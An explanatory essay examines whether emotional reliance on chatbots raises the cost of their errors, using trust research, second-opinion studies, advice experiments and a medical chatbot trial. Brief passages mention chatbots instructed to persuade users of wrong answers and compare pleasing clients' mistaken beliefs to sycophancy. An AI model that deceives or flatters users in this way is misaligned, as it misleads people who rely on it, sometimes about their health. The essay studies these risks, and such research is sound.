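# Emotional reliance on AI and the cost of its errors

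## What is emotional reliance on an AI, and how could it change the cost of an error?

Many people turn to the same AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, for both facts and comfort. Suppose two people who take warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, each ask a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Combining the drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding, but the chatbot tells both people it's fine. One finds the answer plausible but checks the leaflet in the box anyway, sees the warning and buys something else. The other has written to the chatbot every evening since a divorce, about sleep, money and the children, and its replies have always been kind. This answer sounds like the others, and that person takes ibuprofen for two weeks without checking.

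An accuracy score would count the two errors as identical, but the harm differed because of what the two people did next. We can't tell from the story whether the evening conversations caused that difference. Someone who has just divorced may have nobody at home to ask, and would then be in more danger from bad advice whatever they felt about the chatbot. Such isolation, like illness or debt, is a form of vulnerability, which is a separate cause of harm. One hypothesis is that the emotional bond itself makes wrong answers more damaging even when the error rate stays the same, but several of the experiments that tested this most directly found no effect.

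An AI's error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong, regardless of who reads them. Acceptance means that the user believes an answer or acts on it, and researchers have to count it separately for right and wrong answers. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer. Emotional reliance is regularly turning to an AI for comfort, reassurance or help in managing feelings. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance in much the same way and adds that it is not a problem in itself. Either kind of reliance can occur without the other. For example, a person may confide in a chatbot for years and still look up every dose, and a programmer who feels nothing for the tool may paste in its faulty code.

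### Trust in a bond and trust in a track record

The person with the evening habit trusts the chatbot in some sense, and that trust could have different grounds. The usual way to divide them comes from research on office colleagues. McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, separated cognition-based trust, which rests on evidence that a colleague is dependable and competent, from affect-based trust, which rests on emotional ties and mutual care. The distinction applies fairly naturally to AI, where competence-based trust rests on evidence that the adviser is usually right and relational trust rests on a felt bond with it, such as feeling understood or cared for.

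McAllister had 194 managers and professionals rate eleven statements about their trust in particular colleagues, on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement about cognition-based trust said that the colleague's track record gave no reason to doubt their competence. Two about affect-based trust said that the colleague would respond caringly to the respondent's problems, and that both would feel a sense of loss if one of them moved to a different job. As McAllister had predicted, the answers fell into these two groups. The correlation between them was .63, so people who trusted a colleague in one way tended to trust them in the other, with plenty of exceptions. Affect-based trust was higher where the two dealt with each other often and where the colleague lent a sympathetic ear. Surprisingly, cognition-based trust had no significant link to how reliably the colleague did the job, although the colleagues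 rated their own performance and nearly all rated it highly.

In the same article, McAllister theorized that people want some evidence of reliability before they invest emotionally, but that a mature bond may no longer depend on that evidence. People then take the other person's good intentions for granted, and lapses are "discounted in advance or explained away". If something similar happens with a chatbot, a wrong answer would barely reduce the user's trust, and the user would be just as ready to believe the next wrong answer.

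That is a mechanism for the whole hypothesis, but it is much less well supported than the questionnaire results. McAllister took it from earlier psychologists of close relationships, and the survey did not test it. Nor could the survey show whether the bond raised people's opinion of a colleague's competence or the other way round. McAllister also defined affect-based trust as resting on care that both sides feel, and with a chatbot only the user's care is certain.

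In *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022) examined 184 empirical studies of the two forms of trust and concluded that neither the theory nor the common questionnaires were fit for purpose. They argue that the affect-based statements mostly measure judgments about a relationship and hardly touch on emotion. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which the two forms correlated at .76, which is high enough to suggest that people may be reporting one general good opinion twice. They trace the phrase "relational trust" to a 1998 review by Rousseau and colleagues, who used it to mean an emotional response that grows out of attachment and identification.

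Suppose users who say they feel close to an AI also accept more of its answers. They may accept the answers because they feel close to it, or they may think it is good at answering and like it for that reason. Researchers will struggle to separate these explanations with a survey. They have a better chance with an experiment that changes how close users feel but not how accurate the AI is.

### Relying on an AI without trusting it

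Trust of either kind is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that covered autopilots, ship navigation and industrial control systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. In its account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since an operator may trust a machine and not have time to switch it on.

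They describe failures from relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit the controllers could have provided. Researchers call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. The arithmetic below includes disuse, which is easy to forget when the subject is overreliance.

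How much people trust a chatbot can differ widely from how much they rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, notes that someone may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly, or may highly trust a system that agrees with them without ever assessing its advice. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) describe an example of the first case among graduate students in computer science. The students distrusted AI because it invented facts and was weak at mathematics, but they used it constantly because it was available at 2 a.m. and nobody would judge them. They trusted their teaching assistants more but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. One student said of AI, "I use it way more than I probably should."

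The interviews covered only eight students, so they suggest a motive but give little evidence of how common it is. "Reliance" in that study also mostly means how readily the students turned to the AI. By that definition, a student who consults a chatbot ten times a day relies on it heavily, even if they check every reply and accept very little without checking.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, directly measured how often people accepted a chatbot's answers. In their first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 reasoning questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the right answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against the student's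 original answer, whatever it was, and persuaded 61% of the group. The same group afterwards rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7.

The 61% somewhat overstates how often people relied too much on the chatbot. The fifth question was one the student had felt particularly unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of people would have switched by chance. The chatbot was also right in half of those last conversations, so following it was not always overreliance. When the team repeated the experiment with questions that participants had answered correctly and confidently, a chatbot with the same poor record persuaded 21%, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. So people follow an AI they rate poorly mainly when they have little else to go on, as is often the case for someone with a new symptom and no medical training.

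Feedback made much of the difference. Among participants who never learned the right answers, 48% gave up a correct answer they were confident in when urged to by a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row. That was no lower than the 38% for a chatbot that had been right four times, and the difference was too small to draw conclusions from. Ordinary users are more like this group, because people who ask about a medicine or a tax rule rarely find out soon afterward whether the answer was right.

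These chatbots had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary assistant would probably persuade fewer people. But many participants accepted wrong answers from a chatbot they had used for only minutes and had almost no bond with. If users without a bond already accept a large share of wrong answers, an emotional bond can't increase that share as much as it could if the share were small.

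### How many people turn to AI for comfort

Estimates of emotional use vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI*, 2026). In the same survey, 4% reported using them for companionship and 20% for medical advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The share who report getting emotional support is higher among adults under 30, at one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Among American teenagers, 12% seek emotional support or advice from chatbots, according to survey results cited by Nguyen and colleagues.

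British figures look much higher. The UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, and found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. The survey covered companionship and social interaction as well as support, which may explain part of the gap. The figures for weekly use (8%) and daily use (4%) are more useful because emotional reliance means a regular habit rather than occasional use.

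Company data give a far lower number for a narrower category. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The newsletter Platformer calculated that this was around 1.2 million of its more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI looked for worrying patterns, such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, and distinguished these from healthy engagement. It also warns that because these events are so rare, a small change in method can change the estimate a lot, and that its detection has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

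The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the 0.15% in a passage on emotional dependence, which involves craving, unhealthy submission and self-deception. Someone who talks about their day with a chatbot most evenings and sleeps better as a result is emotionally reliant without any of these. So 0.15% is a poor estimate of how many people the hypothesis concerns. The weekly and daily figures from the UK are closer, though they don't show how strong a bond those people feel.

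Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional support from AI usually grows out of practical tasks. They cite a US survey in which about a quarter of AI users had at some time sought emotional support from it, and company reports that put such support at around 3% of interactions on general-purpose systems. In one of their examples, a patient asks a chatbot to help prepare questions for a doctor and ends up telling it how frightened they are. This matters when the chatbot makes an error, because the patient is getting comfort and medical facts from the same source in one conversation. In a UK survey by the Oxford Internet Institute, summarised in its *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, 67% said they trusted these systems for information about health issues.

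Emotional reliance on an AI may also grow with use. Shi and colleagues describe a study, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for taking personal issues to a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for taking them to an AI rose by 11.6%. These preferences barely changed among those who discussed impersonal topics. Participants' reported preferences may differ from what they did, and wanting to talk to an AI about a quarrel doesn't imply believing what it writes about ibuprofen. Still, the study suggests that ordinary use can produce emotional reliance in people who were not looking for a companion.

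### The arithmetic of an error

The expected harm from one answer is a product of three quantities:

*expected harm per answer = error rate × acceptance of wrong answers × damage done before correction*

If the AI answers everyone equally well, the error rate is the same for every user, and emotional reliance can affect the harm only through the other two factors. It might raise acceptance if people who feel cared for stop checking, and it might delay correction if they explain away the first signs of trouble, as McAllister's account would predict. In the opening example, the ibuprofen does more damage over two weeks than over two days.

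The product doesn't include what the user loses on discovering the error. Someone who uses a chatbot as a reference book will be annoyed, but someone who relies on it for comfort may also find it less comforting afterward. The expected size of this cost per answer is the error rate, times the chance that the user discovers a given error, times the loss that the discovery brings. Early discovery limits the damage from the error but makes this loss more certain.

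Evidence on the size of that loss is indirect. Nguyen and colleagues summarise research on the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate, in which users described losing a relationship and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. It is therefore plausible that losing an AI confidant can hurt. But a user who catches a chatbot in a mistake can dismiss the mistake and keep talking to it, which isn't possible after a shutdown.

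This example shows how much acceptance alone can change the outcome. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. An AI gives two users 1,000 answers each, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Acting on a right answer gains the user 1 point, and acting on a wrong one loses 9. User A acts on 90% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. User B, who is closer to the AI and checks less, acts on 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The loss on discovery is set to zero for both users.

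| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers acted on | 855 | 902.5 |
| Wrong answers acted on | 22.5 | 45 |
| Cost of those wrong answers | 202.5 | 405 |
| Net benefit | 652.5 | 497.5 |
| Error rate at which the AI stops being worth using | 18.2% | 10.5% |

Both users gain overall, but B loses about a quarter of the benefit that A gets from an equally accurate AI. B also has much less margin if the AI gets worse. The last row shows the error rate *e* at which gains equal losses. For A, this happens when 0.90 × (1 − *e*) = 0.45 × 9 × *e*, which gives 18.2%. The same calculation for B gives 10.5%. A person who acted on every answer, right or wrong, would break even at exactly 10%, only slightly below B's rate. A has extra margin because A turns down wrong answers much more often than right ones, so discernment protects A more than general caution does.

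The gap could widen if B also took longer to notice mistakes. If that raised the damage per mistake from 9 to 12, B's net benefit would drop to 362.5 and the break-even error rate to 8.1%.

Trust also increases the gain from right answers, so it isn't bad in itself. A third user might be so wary that they act on only half of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones. They would avoid most mistakes, but their net benefit would be 430, which is less than B's. This is the same problem as in the paper mill example. If fewer than about 1.2% of the answers were wrong, B would do better than A, because there would be too few errors to outweigh the good advice that A turns down.

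So it matters how much acceptance rises for right answers and for wrong ones. B acts on 5 percentage points more of the right answers than A does, which is worth 47.5 over the 1,000 answers. At an error rate of 5%, that gain would offset a rise of about 10.6 points in the acceptance of wrong answers, from 45% to roughly 56%. B accepts 90% of wrong answers, so the gain is too small to offset the harm. A study that shows only that people follow an AI more when they feel close to it therefore doesn't establish whether the closeness harms them.

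## Do people who trust a doctor or adviser catch fewer of that person's mistakes?

Researchers have recorded some of what happens when patients who trust their doctor get bad advice, and their findings bear on the example of users A and B, in which B checked less and acted on more wrong answers. Patients who trust their doctor also tend to check less. It is much less clear whether they act on more bad advice as a result, because a trusted doctor may simply be a better doctor, and hardly any study has measured both a patient's trust and the doctor's errors.

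### How often a second opinion changes the first

The obvious way to check a doctor's diagnosis is to ask another doctor. The more often first diagnoses are wrong, the more patients lose by not asking. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such, Lohr and Beckman, 2017) compared the diagnoses patients brought from primary care with those they eventually received from specialists. According to Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group that ran the study, the two agreed in only 12% of 286 cases. Specialists refined the original diagnosis in 66% of cases and replaced it in 21%.

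Clinicians had chosen to refer these patients, presumably often because the case puzzled them, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants made about half of the referrals. The study also treated the specialists' diagnosis as correct. The numbers therefore don't mean that a fifth of family doctors' diagnoses are wrong.

Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, reviewed 33 studies of second opinions that patients sought on their own initiative. They report that the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%. Treatment advice seems to change more often. Jahanzeb (2026), in *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, describes an American programme in which second opinions changed the diagnosis for 5.1% of 588 patients with cancer or blood disorders, but changed the treatment for 27.0%.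 In the wider literature that Jahanzeb reviews, second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12% to 69% of cases, a range too wide to yield a useful average.

Some of the more alarming figures are overstated. A Dutch team studied 188 lung cancer patients and found 91 disagreements between doctors, 53 of which could have had a major effect on outcomes. At most 28% of the patients therefore had a potentially serious disagreement. Greenfield and colleagues write that such disagreements occurred in up to 58% of lung cancer cases, but 58% is the share of the 91 disagreements that were potentially serious.

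A changed opinion doesn't always correct an error. In an American survey that Jahanzeb includes, urologists recommended surgery for prostate cancer more often in second opinions (91%) than in first ones (71%), even for low-risk disease. Comparisons with an outside standard are more informative. In a German study of 164 patients with breast or gynaecological cancers, about 35% of first consultations departed from treatment guidelines, and second opinions improved care in 57% of cases. In another study, of people who asked for a second reading of their breast scans, the first reading had missed 35% of the cancers that doctors then diagnosed. So patients who don't ask for a second opinion give up a real chance of catching a mistake.

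A chatbot user can get a second opinion from another chatbot in seconds, but two models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistake. Human second opinions aren't fully independent either. Dutch cancer specialists told interviewers that they kept quiet about small disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor.

### Who asks, and who feels no need to

Between 6.5% and 42% of cancer patients seek a second opinion, depending on the study. Jahanzeb finds that most who seek one want reassurance or confirmation, and that only 10% to 24% cite dissatisfaction with the first doctor, a poor relationship or a lack of trust. Younger, better educated, wealthier and insured patients generally seek second opinions more often. Some people therefore go without one for reasons unrelated to how they feel about their doctor.

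Trust matters more in the answers of people who never sought a second opinion. Olver, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Second opinions in medical oncology*, surveyed 355 Australian cancer patients, 297 of whom had not sought one. Nearly nine in ten of these patients said they were confident in their first doctor. A quarter said they didn't have enough money, and only 1.4% said they didn't want to upset or annoy the doctor. One patient had in effect received a second opinion without asking, because a team of specialists had already discussed the case. Hospitals often review decisions this way, whereas a chatbot's answer usually reaches the user before anyone else has read it.

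People's own explanations may be wrong, so it helps to compare patients who trusted their doctor with patients who didn't. *Choice of oncologist and influencing factors* (Agarwal, Whisenant and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison among 110 people with pancreatic cancer. Of the 79 who felt comfortable with their first oncologist and trusted them, 42 (53%) saw another oncologist, compared with 23 of the 26 (88%) who lacked that trust. The paper reports an odds ratio of 0.08 for seeing another oncologist among the trusting patients, but odds exaggerate differences between large percentages.

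The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since only three of the distrustful patients stayed with one oncologist. The survey also combined comfort and trust in a single question, which patients answered afterwards, when those who preferred their second oncologist may have remembered the first less kindly. Of the 68 patients who saw someone else, 45 did so because friends or family recommended it. An isolated chatbot user may have nobody to make that suggestion.

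Interviews give a better idea of how trust replaces checking. *Second opinion opportunity declined* (May, Bruch and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 62 German patients who had undergone planned surgery, such as a hysterectomy or a shoulder operation. Fifty-four had not sought a second opinion. Many had known the recommending doctor for years, felt that the doctor understood them, and said that getting a second opinion had never occurred to them. Others had considered it but worried that it would look like distrust.

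A small group of patients in these interviews trusted their doctors a great deal but had very little information. They agreed to surgery on the spot, and none sought a second opinion. May and colleagues thought these patients were comparatively likely to regret the operation, and one patient called it the biggest mistake of her life. She also said she had no choice but to trust her doctors, which suggests her trust came more from dependence than from affection. About a quarter of the patients who distrusted their doctor and struggled with the decision sought a second opinion.

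Some of this should carry over to AI. Embarrassment should matter less, because a chatbot user can look up an answer privately. But most of the Australian patients gave confidence in the source as their reason, and people could easily feel that confidence in software. A 66-year-old man told the interviewers for *Seeing It from Both Sides*, a study of patients' role in hospital safety, that he had "total trust" in the staff and wouldn't know about a mistake that hadn't harmed him.

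But none of these studies counted the mistakes that trusting patients missed. If patients mostly trust doctors who deserve it, checking them less often is sensible. Trust may be a poor guide to competence, though, as McAllister's survey of managers suggested. Patients are probably less able than managers to judge competence, since few can assess a diagnosis.

### Seeing the same doctor for years

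Research on continuity of care, which means seeing the same doctor over time, comes closer to measuring actual harm. Cancer is a useful test because the start and end of a delay in diagnosis can both be dated. In *Patient–doctor continuity and diagnosis of cancer*, Ridd, Santos Ferreira and colleagues (2015) studied the records of about 18,500 patients in England with breast, bowel or lung cancer. For each patient, they found the first visit at which a general practitioner (GP) recorded a relevant symptom, then calculated what share of the patient's visits over two years had been to that GP.

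Overall, continuity made almost no difference to how soon patients were diagnosed. For bowel cancer, each extra 10 percentage points of continuity was associated with a 1% longer wait for a diagnosis, or about seven days at most. There was no overall effect for breast or lung cancer. Splitting the two years at the first recorded symptom, however, showed opposite patterns for bowel and lung cancer. Patients who had mostly seen that GP before the symptom were diagnosed slightly later, while those who kept seeing the same GP afterwards were diagnosed earlier, by up to 14 days for bowel cancer and 18 for lung cancer.

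Ridd and colleagues suggest that a doctor who knows a patient well may attribute a new complaint to an old problem, and that a doctor who has already heard about a symptom feels responsible for following it up. A chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations could also misattribute a new complaint, for instance by blaming tiredness on the divorce the user has written about for months. It is less likely to follow up on a symptom, because a chatbot generally waits for the user to come back.

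Both explanations concern what the doctor does, while the hypothesis about emotional reliance is mostly about what the patient does. *Progress with relationship continuity 2012, a British perspective* reports an older suggestion by Vedsted and Olesen that early reassurance from a trusted doctor might persuade a seriously ill patient that nothing is wrong. The patient might then wait longer to return when the symptoms persist. This is very close to the ibuprofen example, except that the problem is a delay in correction instead of a failure to check. The English records can't isolate this effect, although a large one would probably have lengthened the overall wait by more than a week.

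There is also evidence in the other direction. Mainous, Kern and colleagues (2004), in *The relationship between continuity of care and trust with stage of cancer*, interviewed 119 people with newly diagnosed breast or bowel cancer. Those who trusted their regular doctor more had earlier-stage cancer, while continuity of care made no significant difference. Perhaps trusting patients mention symptoms sooner. The diagnosis may also have affected their trust, since all of them already knew how their case had turned out. In *How do colorectal cancer patients rate their GP*, almost 30% of the patients who had waited a long time for a diagnosis gave their GP a low rating for confidence and trust. A late diagnosis can evidently damage trust, which would make trust look protective even if it had no effect.

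Family doctors' practices show a similar difference between trust and familiarity. *Associations between diagnostic activity and measures of patient experience in primary care* describes an earlier study of 600 English practices. Urgent referrals led to a smaller share of cancer diagnoses in practices where patients found it easier to see a preferred doctor, but a larger share where patients reported more confidence and trust. Averages for whole practices are weak evidence about individual patients, but the contrast is a reason not to use the length of a relationship, or the number of months someone has used a chatbot, as a measure of trust.

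The apparent benefit of staying with the same GP is much larger than a possible delay of a week. In *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, Engström, André and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 studies and concluded that higher continuity probably lowers premature mortality by 10% to 15%. Four of the studies, with 5.6 million participants, measured deaths. In one of them, from Norway, the odds of dying fell steadily the longer patients had the same GP. They were 8% lower after two or three years than after one year, and 25% lower after more than 15 years.

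All 18 studies were observational. People with stable lives may be more likely both to keep the same doctor and to stay healthy, and a practice where patients can always see the same GP may be better staffed. Most of the studies adjusted for existing illness and several measured continuity before the outcomes, which makes these explanations less likely but can't rule them out. I would still give this evidence more weight than the finding on cancer delay.

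In their review, Engström and colleagues give reasons why seeing the same doctor helps patients, but these apply only partly to AI. Patients who see one doctor repeatedly trust that doctor more and take more of their medicine, which helps when the prescription is right. The doctor also gets to know the patient, can notice that they look worse than last month, and feels more responsible for them. People can come to trust a chatbot that lacks this knowledge of them. Engström and colleagues also note that a doctor who feels for a patient may avoid difficult subjects and so delay a diagnosis.

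### How much weight people give to advice

Nobody assigns patients at random to trust their doctor, so these studies can't settle cause and effect. Psychologists have a laboratory method that gets closer, the judge-advisor experiment. A participant (the judge) estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The researchers calculate how far the participant moved:

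*weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

The weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate towards an adviser's, from 0 if they ignore the advice to 1 if they adopt it completely. Someone who first guesses that a meal has 400 calories, hears 520 from an adviser and settles on 448 has moved 48 of a possible 120 calories, a weight of 0.4. Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, report an average weight of 0.39. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, summarise the usual finding, which is that people discount advice and stick too closely to their own first estimates.

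People usually give advice too little weight, so anything that makes them give it more can improve their answers. But the weight alone doesn't show whether their answers improved. Suppose the meal has 500 calories and a second adviser says 200. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

| | Discerning judge | Trusting judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the good advice (520) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
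| Final estimate and error | 448, off by 52 | 472, off by 28 |
| Weight on the bad advice (200) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Final estimate and error | 360, off by 140 | 280, off by 220 |
| Average error | 96 | 124 |

Without advice, both would have been off by 100. The trusting judge gains more from the good adviser but ends up worse off than with no advice, because the bad adviser has just as much influence. An experiment has to vary the quality of the advice to detect this.

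*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight experiments in which anxious people sought more advice and relied on it more than people in a neutral state. They relied on it more because anxiety lowered their confidence in their own judgment. Anxious participants also failed to distinguish good advice from bad, or advisers with a conflict of interest from those without one.

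In these experiments the anxiety had nothing to do with the adviser, and participants had no bond with the adviser. The result therefore supports the rival hypothesis that anxiety, rather than emotional reliance, leads people to accept bad advice. A frightened person who asks a chatbot about a lump may accept a wrong answer because they are frightened, and would have accepted it from a stranger. If so, anxiety may also explain a survey finding of more overreliance among emotionally reliant users. Comfort might even help if it calmed people enough to restore their judgment, though these experiments didn't test that.

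Gratitude is closer to what a person feels toward a kind adviser, and the evidence on its effects is more favourable. In *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (2008), Gino and Schweitzer put people into a grateful, neutral or angry mood before they made estimates with the help of advice. Grateful people trusted the adviser more and took more advice than people in a neutral mood, while angry people took less. The grateful group also made the most accurate estimates, which makes sense when the advice is useful and people normally discount it too heavily. The study doesn't show how gratitude affects people who receive bad advice, and the participants' gratitude, like the anxiety in the later study, came from something other than the adviser.

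Friendship matters most in matters of taste, where there is no right answer. According to Krügel and colleagues, people prefer friends to strangers as advisers on songs, films and restaurants, apparently because they expect similar people to reason as they do. Expertise counts for more in questions of fact. People often ask different advisers for each, such as a friend about a film and a pharmacist about a pill. A general-purpose chatbot answers both questions in the same voice, so people who come to trust it on matters of taste could also trust it on matters of fact.

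Advice can have a large effect even when people have no bond with the adviser. Krügel and colleagues asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five others. When an unnamed "moral advisor" argued in favour, 75% agreed that it was right, compared with 18% when the adviser argued against. Giving only the recommendation, without arguments, hardly changed the figures (78% and 19%), and naming ChatGPT as the source made no significant difference. People may be glad of any way out of a hard choice, and many of the questions they bring to a confidant are hard in the same way.

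### Paying for an adviser's reassurance

People may also stay with a mediocre adviser because the adviser calms them. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) proposes an explanation for why investors hire managers who, on average, do worse than the market after fees. In its model, managers are valuable partly because investors find the same risk easier to bear with someone they trust. A trusted manager can therefore charge more than an equally good rival who is less trusted.

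In a simplified version, let *R* be the yearly return above a savings account, *f* the fee, and *a* how heavily the risk weighs on the investor with a given manager. If the investor chooses how much to put in, the benefit they expect is proportional to (*R* − *f*)² ÷ *a*. Suppose *R* is 5 percentage points, and *a* is 1 with the trusted manager and 1.5 with a stranger who charges nothing. The investor prefers the trusted manager until (5 − *f*)² falls to 25 ÷ 1.5, which happens at a fee of about 0.9 points a year. The investor would therefore pay nearly a fifth of the return for reassurance alone.

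This investor may still be better off trusting the manager, since they might otherwise leave the money in a savings account and earn less. Similarly, someone who would ask nobody about a symptom may be better off with a comforting chatbot that is sometimes wrong. But the model also implies that when clients hold mistaken beliefs about the market, managers do better by catering to those beliefs than by correcting them, which resembles sycophancy in an AI. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how many errors trusting clients miss.

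*Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) reports experiments in which advisers who stood to gain from misleading a client gave more biased advice when they knew that a second opinion was available. They were more inclined to treat the exchange as business and to look after their own profit.

The finding could apply to the people who build a chatbot, though not directly to the chatbot, which earns no commission on its answers. A company that tells users to check important information may feel less obliged to prevent errors itself, and the users who trust the chatbot most are probably the least likely to check. A doctor who felt less obliged to prevent errors would still risk a lawsuit or the loss of a licence.

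### When the mistake comes to light

Discovering a mistake can make a patient or client trust an adviser less, even when the mistake is caught in time to prevent any damage. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, but the mistake was always corrected before the schedule was final. Participants who saw the mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again. When an AI assistant made the correction, their trust in the assistant didn't increase.

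Those participants had known their adviser for minutes. People with a longer history may be more forgiving of small errors. In *Factors associated with the public's trust in physicians*, an interview study in Lebanon, most participants said that minor mistakes didn't affect their trust in a doctor, but that repeated misdiagnosis could make them leave or seek a second opinion. Trust also depends on what the doctor does afterwards. In *Evaluating the expected effects of disclosure of patient safety incidents*, Korean respondents judged hypothetical cases. Major harm lowered the doctor's trust score by 1.85 points compared with minor harm, and full disclosure raised it by 1.24.

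Patients can probably take a doctor's disclosure of an error as a sign of honesty because it invites complaints and legal claims. A chatbot can apologise whenever a user objects, even when its original answer was right, so the user learns very little from the apology. The chatbot also can't disclose an error that neither it nor the user has detected, and it usually has no colleague who might notice the error.

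Some failures upset people more than their practical consequences would explain. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Koehler and Gershoff (2003) studied betrayals, in which something meant to protect people causes the harm it should prevent. Participants felt worse about these acts than about identical acts by someone with no duty to protect, and wanted them punished more harshly. In one choice between two air bags, the first left a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. The second left a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill the occupant. Most people chose the first to avoid the risk of betrayal, although the second roughly halved their chance of dying.

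Air bags have no intentions, so people can evidently react this way to a product. A chatbot that someone relies on for comfort, or that a company markets as a health companion, could provoke the same response. The user might then be harmed by abandoning it for a source that is wrong more often. But Koehler and Gershoff's participants had no emotional history with any of the products, so the experiments don't show that a closer bond would strengthen the reaction.

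Research on customers does address closeness, and its results conflict. *Service Failure and Recovery* (Hess, Ganesan and Klein, 2003) found that customers who expected to continue a relationship with a business demanded less of it after a failure and were more likely to see the cause as temporary. That fits McAllister's idea that people in a close relationship explain lapses away. *Customer Betrayal and Retaliation* (Grégoire and Fisher, 2008) found that among customers who thought a company had treated them unfairly, those with a stronger relationship felt more betrayed. Both findings can be true, because a loyal customer may excuse an honest mistake and still resent unfair treatment more than a stranger would.

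The closest parallel to a warm chatbot is probably a field experiment by Aaker, Fournier and Brasel (2004), *When Good Brands Do Bad*. They ran an online photography service for two months in two versions, one with a sincere, caring personality and one with an exciting, irreverent one. Customers' relationship with the sincere version deepened over time when nothing went wrong. But after each version told some customers that it had lost their photographs, the relationship with the sincere version suffered and did not recover, while the relationship with the exciting version held up surprisingly well.

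## What happens when people follow a chatbot's wrong medical advice?

Studies of patients and doctors could rarely count the mistakes that patients accepted, because nobody had graded the doctors' advice. These mistakes are easier to count with chatbots, because researchers can write a medical case with a known answer, let people discuss it with a chatbot, and compare the chatbot's own answer with what the people decide. In these studies, people accepted bad answers but also failed to use good ones.

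### The Oxford trial

In the largest experiment of this kind, at the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to judge medical scenarios as if they had encountered them at home (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Doctors helped write the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and another about a new mother who feels constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

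The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three AI models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source. The control group typically used a search engine, according to the AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary for American family physicians. Given the full scenarios on their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. Chatbot users did no better than the control group on either measure.

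Deciding what to do matters more for harm than naming the condition. A person with a bleed on the brain doesn't need to know what it's called as long as they go to hospital. Even with a complete description, the models picked the wrong course of action in nearly 44% of cases. When a human user was added, accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points in naming the condition and about 12 in deciding what to do.

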